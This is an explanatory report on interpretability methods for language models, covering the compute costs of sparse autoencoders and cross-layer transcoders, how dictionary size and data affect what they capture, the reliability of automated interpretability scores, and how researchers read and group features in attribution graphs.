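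Training a single SAE for *Gemma Scope* took relatively little compute. Eight of Google's TPU v3 chips could process a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds for an SAE with 131,000 features, so 8 billion tokens took about a day. SAEs on small models need even less compute. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) reports training one for Gemma 2 2B in 8.2 hours on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. *Gemma Scope* required a lot of compute overall because it repeated the training for every site, layer and level of sparsity.

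Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025. McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters for it. The release covers five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs at three sites, plus transcoders with and without skip paths, in sizes of about 16,000 and 256,000 features. Four layers in each model also have wider SAEs. Crosscoders, a kind of SAE whose features reconstruct activations at several layers, cover those four layers together. The release includes versions of all of these for the chat-tuned models.

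Only the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, have CLTs. If each layer keeps the same number of features, a deeper model has more features and each of them writes to more layers, so the number of parameters in a CLT grows with the square of the depth. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a width of 5,376. With 16,000 features per layer, its per-layer transcoders have about 11 billion parameters in total, and a CLT would have about 175 billion. McDougall and colleagues used sparse kernels to make the number of operations grow roughly in proportion to depth, but had to spread the parameters over many chips.

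Models that cover several layers took much more compute to train than single-layer ones, so McDougall and colleagues built them from features they had already trained. Simply joining the single-layer dictionaries produced many duplicates, because the same concept often had a feature at several layers. So they went through the layers in order, and whenever they chose a feature, they removed the later-layer features most similar to it. They began training with many features active per token and lowered the number over 50,000 steps. In a crosscoder trained this way, the decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting points.

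If single-layer features are a good starting point for a CLT, some of the money spent on them also counts towards the CLT, so the two research programmes compete less for the same budget.

### What a smaller group pays

Academic groups can now train CLTs for small models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for training and analysing them. The team trained a CLT on Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers, using 300 million tokens. Training took 17 hours on a server with eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours.

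The library's CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B reportedly explain about 70–80% of the variance, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. These scores are higher than Anthropic's, but the language models are much smaller and the prompts differ, so the CLTs aren't necessarily better.

The training time is more informative. The rule of six operations per parameter puts this run at about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, which eight H100s at half their peak speed should finish in about two and a half hours. The run took seven times as long, even though the library switches to a sparse kernel once few enough features are active. Loading data and communication between chips probably took up the extra time. With the same slowdown, Anthropic's estimate of 210 H100-hours for Gemma 2 2B would rise to about 1,500.

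Draye and colleagues also cut the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4, mainly by saving each number in 8 bits. This introduces an error of 12.5%, which is noticeable when the CLT itself leaves 20–30% of the variance unexplained. A group with enough disk space may prefer not to use the 8-bit format.

The final training run often uses only a small part of the total compute. When Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with neurons, training five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 hours on an Nvidia H200. Experiments with different training settings took at least 525 hours, and their tests took over 200 more. The problem is worse for CLTs, because every trial run has to train all the layers together.

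### The cost of using a trained dictionary

Once an SAE has been trained, listing the features active on a prompt takes one run of the language model and one multiplication by the encoder. An attribution graph takes more computation. To find the edges into each feature, Ameisen and colleagues run a separate backward pass through the language model for every active feature on every token.

A 50-token prompt with 100 active features per token therefore needs about 5,000 backward passes, which take a few seconds for Gemma 2 2B on an H100. A longer prompt has more active features and also makes each pass slower, so the total time grows with the square of the prompt's length. At 2,000 tokens, the same calculation takes over an hour. Researchers can shorten this by starting from the output and following only the most influential features, but they may miss some paths.

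Researchers partly choose how many features are active. Lindsey and colleagues got the best graphs by training transcoders with 5 to 10 times as many active features as they wanted to keep, then pruning. This improves the graph for a given final size, but the graph takes 5 to 10 times as much compute to produce.

Labelling takes more compute as dictionaries grow. The library by Draye and colleagues runs about 10 million tokens through the CLT, saves the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and can then prompt a language model to describe the feature. If each description requires 2,000 tokens of examples, labelling the roughly one million features in the Llama CLT would take 2 billion tokens, and labelling a 30-million-feature CLT would take 60 billion. Checking the labels takes further model calls; Shabalin and Piotrowski used between 50,000 and 80,000 calls to Claude for one of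 their tests. Someone who only wants to read a few graphs can label just the features that appear in them, but an auditor who wants to search the whole dictionary for a worrying concept has to label every feature first.

Human time may be the most serious limit, because better hardware doesn't reduce it. Ameisen and colleagues say that even pruned graphs take a lot of time and effort to understand, and that grouping features by hand is labour-intensive. If only about a quarter of prompts give a satisfying graph, a researcher has to study about four for each success, and then test the explanation with interventions. Lindsey and colleagues propose measuring how long researchers using different tools take to correctly explain a strange behaviour after noticing it. That would be a much better basis for choosing a method than H100-hours, since a CLT that saved experts a few hours on every prompt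 would soon justify the compute used to train it.

### What more spending buys

Reconstruction improves predictably with dictionary size at the layers where researchers first fitted scaling laws, but the gain varies by layer. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) fitted separate laws to 844 of the *Gemma Scope* SAEs, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It links the differences between layers to the shape of their activations. If activations lie along a curved surface, a sum of a few straight directions can only approximate them, which may leave the kind of error floor that Gao and colleagues found. At the six layers with enough dictionary sizes to estimate this floor, the estimates followed the order that the geometry predicted. Six layers in two related models are weak support for a general law, but a laboratory should at least test a few sizes at each layer before training the largest dictionary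 at every layer.

Adding features can also reduce the error without capturing any new concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, study concepts that vary continuously, such as the time of day, which a model might represent as points around a circle. They trained small SAEs on a circle and found that the SAEs kept lowering their loss by covering it with more and narrower features, using up to dozens of them. In a real dictionary, those features might otherwise have represented rarer concepts.

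Their model treats training as a decision about how many features to give each concept. Suppose the ith most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and giving it n features reduces its loss to n^−β. The best allocation gives each concept features until one more would bring the same benefit everywhere:

n_i ∝ i^−(1+α)/(1+β)

If β is larger than α, each concept soon has enough features, and the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the dictionary. If β is smaller than α, the most common concepts keep absorbing features, and

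concepts found ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

where N is the dictionary size. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary 10 times as large finds only 5.4 times as many concepts. In one simulation, a single very common continuous concept took so many features that a dictionary of 100 million represented only 3 million concepts.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as direction, the SAEs stopped adding features early, and real activations may well vary in this way. Word frequencies also give some reason for optimism, because under Zipf's law α is close to zero, so β can't be much smaller. But the concepts inside a model may not be distributed like words. Until someone measures this, a laboratory can't assume that a dictionary with ten times as many features contains ten times as many concepts.

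More training data has diminishing returns too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million, using three language models and four types of SAE. With 25 or 50 million tokens, the SAEs preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as with 500 million, and even with 5 million the gap was modest. Single features identified known concepts about as well with less data. Automated interpretability scores did not consistently improve with more data.

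The features kept changing. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens had a close match in the SAE trained on 500 million. With 50 million tokens, the share rose to 29%. A 100% match would be unrealistic, since even SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts have many features that don't match. But features can clearly keep changing after reconstruction error levels off. *Cross-Layer TopK* stopped training at 3.2 billion tokens because reconstruction had stopped improving, and these results suggest that this is a poor guide to whether its features would recur in another run.

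Training on a tenth of the data would cost about a tenth as much, which is attractive for someone who only needs good reconstructions. The saving is unlikely to apply to the largest dictionaries. Ghosh and colleagues describe SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features in detail, whereas the 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet could represent concepts that occur about once in 12 million tokens. Such a concept would appear about four times in a sample of 50 million tokens, probably too few to learn a feature for it.

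## What is gained and lost in readability

An explanation that reproduces a model's output is of little use if nobody can understand it. A feature is readable when a person can predict from a short description where it will be active. Even an explanation built from readable features may have too many of them, or too many links between them, for anyone to follow.

### How automated scores work

Researchers can't read thousands of features by hand, so they usually have a language model do it. In the pipeline that Paulo and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 70B sees 40 short texts on which a feature is active, with the active tokens highlighted, and writes a description. The texts come in equal numbers from ten levels of activation strength, so weak activations count as well as strong ones. The same model then has to use the description in three tests:

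- For detection, it sees 50 texts on which the feature is active and 50 on which it isn't, and has to tell them apart.
- For fuzzing, it sees texts with some tokens highlighted and judges whether the feature is really active on those tokens.
- For simulation, it predicts the feature's strength on each token. The score measures how well the predictions correlate with the true strengths.

Guessing gives 50% on detection and fuzzing, so a feature that scores 80% is only 30 points better than chance.

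A wrong description can still score well. Suppose a feature is active only on the word "violin" and the description is "musical instruments". All 50 texts that activate the feature mention an instrument and few of the other 50 do, so the detection score will be close to 100%. Texts about pianos and drums would expose the mistake, but a random sample contains few of them.

People make similar mistakes. One feature in Ameisen and colleagues' addition circuit responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but they took it to represent sums ending in 5, because a 5 tended to come next in the texts that activated it. In arithmetic, they could check a feature on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They expect such distinctions to be much harder to draw among, for example, dozens of features related to refusal, where no such complete test exists.

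### Transcoders compared with sparse autoencoders

Paulo and colleagues compared SAEs and skip transcoders on four language models. For each model, the two had the same number of features, the same number active per token (32 in the table) and the same training text. The loss increase is a percentage of the original model's loss.

| Model | Detection, SAE (%) | Detection, skip transcoder (%) | Loss increase, SAE (%) | Loss increase, skip transcoder (%) |
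|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2 | 80.9 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7 | 83.8 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7 | 79.4 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8 | 79.6 | 1.60 | 0.53 |

The skip transcoders did better than the SAEs on both measures in every model, and fuzzing and simulation gave the same ranking. Their descriptions also stayed more accurate than those of SAE features as activations got weaker. The gap in detection was smallest in Gemma 2 2B, the largest model, though four models are too few to show a trend.

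The SAEs in this comparison reconstructed the output of an MLP layer, so their features responded to that output, whereas a transcoder's features respond to the layer's input. Some of the difference in readability may therefore come from what the features respond to rather than from modelling the computation. In a small comparison of transcoders with SAEs on the layer's input, Dunefsky and colleagues found almost no difference in how many features were interpretable. The results of Paulo and colleagues are a good reason to follow their recommendation and prefer transcoders to SAEs on MLP outputs, but these results don't show that transcoder features are more readable than those of SAEs on the residual stream, the kind used in most work on larger dictionaries.

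### What the skip path hides

Paulo and colleagues also trained transcoders without the skip path on Pythia-160M. These transcoders had a detection score of 78.7%, so most of the gain in readability doesn't depend on the skip path. But they increased the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE did. With 64 active features, the increase was 1.46%, compared with 0.79% for the SAE. In these runs, transcoders needed the skip path to be both more readable and more accurate than the SAE.

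Interpretability scores don't measure how much readability is lost to a skip transcoder's linear path, because they are based only on the features. A skip transcoder could compute nearly all of its output through the linear path and still have features with excellent descriptions. In Gemma 2 2B, the path is a matrix of about 5.3 million weights that acts on every token.

A linear path can hide only some of the computation, because its response to two inputs together is the sum of its responses to each. It could add information about France whenever "Paris" appears, but it couldn't by itself identify "Paris Hilton" as a person. Steps that depend on a combination of inputs still have to go through the features.

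Simple associations can still move into the skip path, where features don't show them, and some of these associations answer factual questions. An attribution graph might then show a Paris feature acting directly on a later France feature, without indicating which layer supplied the fact. Paulo and colleagues think the skip path keeps the features from doing redundant work. Until someone analyses what the path does, it will be unclear how much readability is lost for the gain in accuracy.

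### Features that are too narrow

Larger dictionaries have features for rarer concepts, but they also split common concepts into several narrower features, which researchers call feature splitting. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an SAE with separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. The narrower features may each be easy to describe, but a reader has to notice that they belong together.

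A related problem, feature absorption, is harder to spot. A feature for female names should be active on "Mary", "Jane" and "Lily". If the dictionary also has a feature for "Lily", that feature can learn to write the direction for female names as well as its own. The training objective rewards this because only one feature then needs to be active on "Lily". The general feature ends up active on female names other than "Lily". Its label will look right on almost every text, but someone who used the feature to check whether the model had represented "Lily" as a female name would wrongly conclude that it hadn't.

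Transcoders have the same problems. Paulo and colleagues found about as much absorption in them as in SAEs, although the measurements were noisy. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a CLT feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say during" feature would be. Each feature they found covered only some of the prompts, and the features became less general as the CLT grew.

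Both automated interpretability measures improved over the same range of CLT sizes. The larger CLTs were trained for longer, which may explain part of the improvement, but narrow features are also easier to describe. The scores can therefore rise even as the list of features becomes harder to use. Smaller CLTs might have more general features, but they would capture less of the model's computation.

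### Different dictionaries for the same model

If splitting depends on dictionary size, it's unclear which size gives the right features. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs don't find canonical units, meaning a single correct set of parts that everything else divides into. For example, a dictionary may have one feature for red triangles instead of separate features for red and for triangles. Both versions are readable and can reconstruct the activation equally well, but the combined version needs one active unit instead of two.

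Paulo and Belrose reported in another 2025 paper that even SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, learn different features from different random starts. The labels can still be accurate, just as two accurate maps can divide a city into different districts. But finding a feature in one SAE is weak evidence that the model itself treats the concept as a unit. A researcher can at least check whether the feature recurs in a second SAE, as Delisle and Tan did.

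Rescaling the activations can also change the features an SAE finds. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) generated data from 16 known directions in an eight-dimensional space, then stretched some dimensions up to 100 times more than others. The stretching is reversible, so it loses no information. SAEs trained in the original coordinates found directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.84 to the true ones, compared with 0.50 for SAEs trained on the stretched data. When they generated the data in the stretched coordinates instead, removing the stretching made recovery worse. For a real language model, nobody knows in advance which coordinates are right.

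### Dictionaries with several levels

One remedy for splitting and absorption is to let general and specific features exist side by side. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, divides its features into groups. The first group has to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first two groups together, and so on:

L = Σ_l ‖x − (x̂_1 + … + x̂_l)‖²

Here x̂_l is the contribution of group l. Suppose that female names have the direction (1, 0) and "Lily" adds (0, 1), so the activation is (1, 1). In an ordinary SAE, a Lily feature that writes (1, 1) reconstructs this perfectly by itself, so absorption uses one fewer active feature without increasing the error. In a Matryoshka SAE with the general feature in the first group, absorption raises that group's squared error from 1 to 2, because the general feature is inactive. If the general feature stays active, the Lily feature in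 the second group supplies the remaining (0, 1).

Cao and colleagues tested this approach on one layer of GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 features. Matryoshka SAEs had less splitting and absorption than ordinary TopK SAEs at every sparsity level tested. A different hierarchical design, the matching pursuit SAE, reconstructed activations best but had the most splitting and absorption, so better reconstruction can come with less readable features.

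A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which specific features belong to which general one. Researchers usually infer this afterwards from

coverage = tokens where both are active ÷ tokens where the specific feature is active

Cao and colleagues show that this can mislead. One feature responded to times such as "weekdays" and "morning", but also weakly to political words, so a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" had perfect coverage and appeared to be a special case of the time feature. Another feature had no clear meaning but was active on 20% of tokens, so it appeared to be the parent of many unrelated features.

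The Tree SAE builds the hierarchy into the model by assigning each specific feature a parent and allowing the feature to be active only when its parent is. In the two-level version, the upper level has 6,144 features and the lower level has 18,432. During training, an algorithm periodically moves unused features to parents where reconstruction needs more improvement.

To test the pairs, the researchers trained a probe to detect where the specific feature in each pair was active. They then checked whether both features' decoder directions were among the five most similar to the probe's direction. Tree SAEs produced substantially more passing pairs than the other designs, partly because their structure and loss push them towards what the test measures. Features with the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, which suggests that they divide the parent's meaning instead of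 duplicating one another.

Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on splitting, absorption and interpretability, and they reconstructed activations better. But they have more dead features than other SAEs, and some of their pairs still fail the test. The results are encouraging for a small model, but nobody seems to have shown that a hierarchical dictionary would produce the missing "during" feature in a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku.

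### Readable features without a trained model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find readable features in an untrained language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A later version of the paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, makes this claim for many settings but not all.

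An SAE can find easily described features in a random network because the network still gives every token its own vector, which lets features match particular words. A high score can therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter relays other researchers' view that the random-network results are valid but partly due to the scoring pipeline.

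Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They first tested SAEs with the correct dictionary size and sparsity on artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three types recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type recovered 3 of the 3,200.

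This shows that reconstruction can be good even when the features are wrong. How often this happens in real models is uncertain, since their features, unlike the artificial ones, aren't independent of one another. The artificial data may also be unusually crowded, with 20 active features sharing 100 dimensions.

The researchers used real activations from one layer of Gemma 2 2B and an SAE with about 74,000 features, 160 of them active per token. They compared ordinary training with versions that kept some directions at or near their random starting values. Besides variance explained, the table includes results from two practical tests. Probing measures how accurately the best single feature detects a concept such as sentiment, where guessing gives 0.50. Editing measures whether changing features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which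 language Parisians speak.

| Restriction | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder stays within cosine similarity 0.80 of its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder stays within 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Decoder stays within 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The automated interpretability score was 0.90 with ordinary training and 0.88 when the decoder had to stay within 0.80 of its random start. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures can't be used to confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features.

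The restricted SAEs are less random than this suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.80 to its starting point can have a similarity of about 0.60 to a learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of around 0.02. The restriction therefore leaves a lot of room for learning, and the editing score falls as the restriction tightens.

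Interpretability and probing scores also depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Every version with a restricted decoder still had a trained encoder, so fixing the encoder is a fairer control for these scores. Fixing it made features much less interpretable. Only about 30% scored above 0.7, whereas ordinary training gave an average of 0.90. Learning makes SAE features more readable, but some random features will also look readable when there are tens of thousands to choose from.

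By the researchers' own statistics, ordinary training also did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, across three layers in two language models. They describe their work as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs, and nobody seems to have published a direct reply. They didn't run the test on transcoders, so transcoders' higher interpretability scores haven't yet been checked this way.

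Some of the measures are unreliable for other reasons. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. Two of its measures failed badly enough that Chanin advises against using them, and the rest were noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed. A small difference between two SAEs' scores on these tests is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

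### Reading a whole graph

Transcoders are meant to make whole explanations easier to follow, and how much easier depends heavily on whether they are cross-layer or per-layer. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path is 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. This difference matters more when paths branch. If every node had three important inputs, a reader would have about 13 routes to follow at the shorter length and 58 at the longer one.

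Shorter paths are also less likely to be broken by a missing feature. If a chain has seven near-identical features and the dictionary lacks one of them, a researcher can't trace the chain any further back. The CLT shortens paths partly by merging steps that the original model may actually take.

Most graphs still need heavy pruning. The default settings of Ameisen and colleagues typically keep only about one edge in 500. In their security group example, each node removed lowered completeness more as the graph shrank. Removing the 99 least influential of 236 nodes lowered completeness by 0.04, while going from the last 55 nodes to 27 lowered it by 0.12, roughly ten times as much per node.

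### What grouping by hand leaves out

The remaining nodes are often fragments of the same idea, so researchers group them into supernodes. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model answers "basketball" with 65% confidence. In the simplified graph, "plays" and "sport" lead to features that promote sports in general, while the name leads to features for basketball. Suppressing either group greatly affected the answer but had comparatively little effect on the other group, which supports the idea that the two paths are parallel.

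The group labelled "Michael Jordan" is much more varied than its name suggests. It contains features for "Michael", for the full name and for other celebrities, and some that mix unrelated meanings. One of them is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues include such features if they share the aspect that matters for the prompt. This seems sensible for explaining one answer, but it hides any differences in what the features do and makes the model's representation look cleaner than it is.

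They tried to automate the grouping by comparing decoder directions or links, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. They say that grouping by hand probably loses information and makes it hard to test whether a mechanism carries over to other prompts, where a different subset of the same features may be active. Another researcher might also group the features differently and reach a different explanation from the same graph.

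Graphs also normally leave out inactive features, which a reader may need to know about. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph doesn't show them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This method works when a researcher already suspects that an inactive feature matters.

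An SAE at one layer gives a much simpler explanation. For the Kobe Bryant question, Templeton and colleagues could list the five features with the largest effects on the answer, which a person can read in seconds. A graph with 55 nodes has 55 labels to check and up to 1,485 possible links between them. But the SAE's list is short because the researchers had already chosen the layer and ranked the features by their effect on one answer. It also doesn't show how the features are connected. The list is enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether a concept was present, but one who wants to know how the model got from Bryant to Sacramento needs the links, even though they make the explanation much harder to read.
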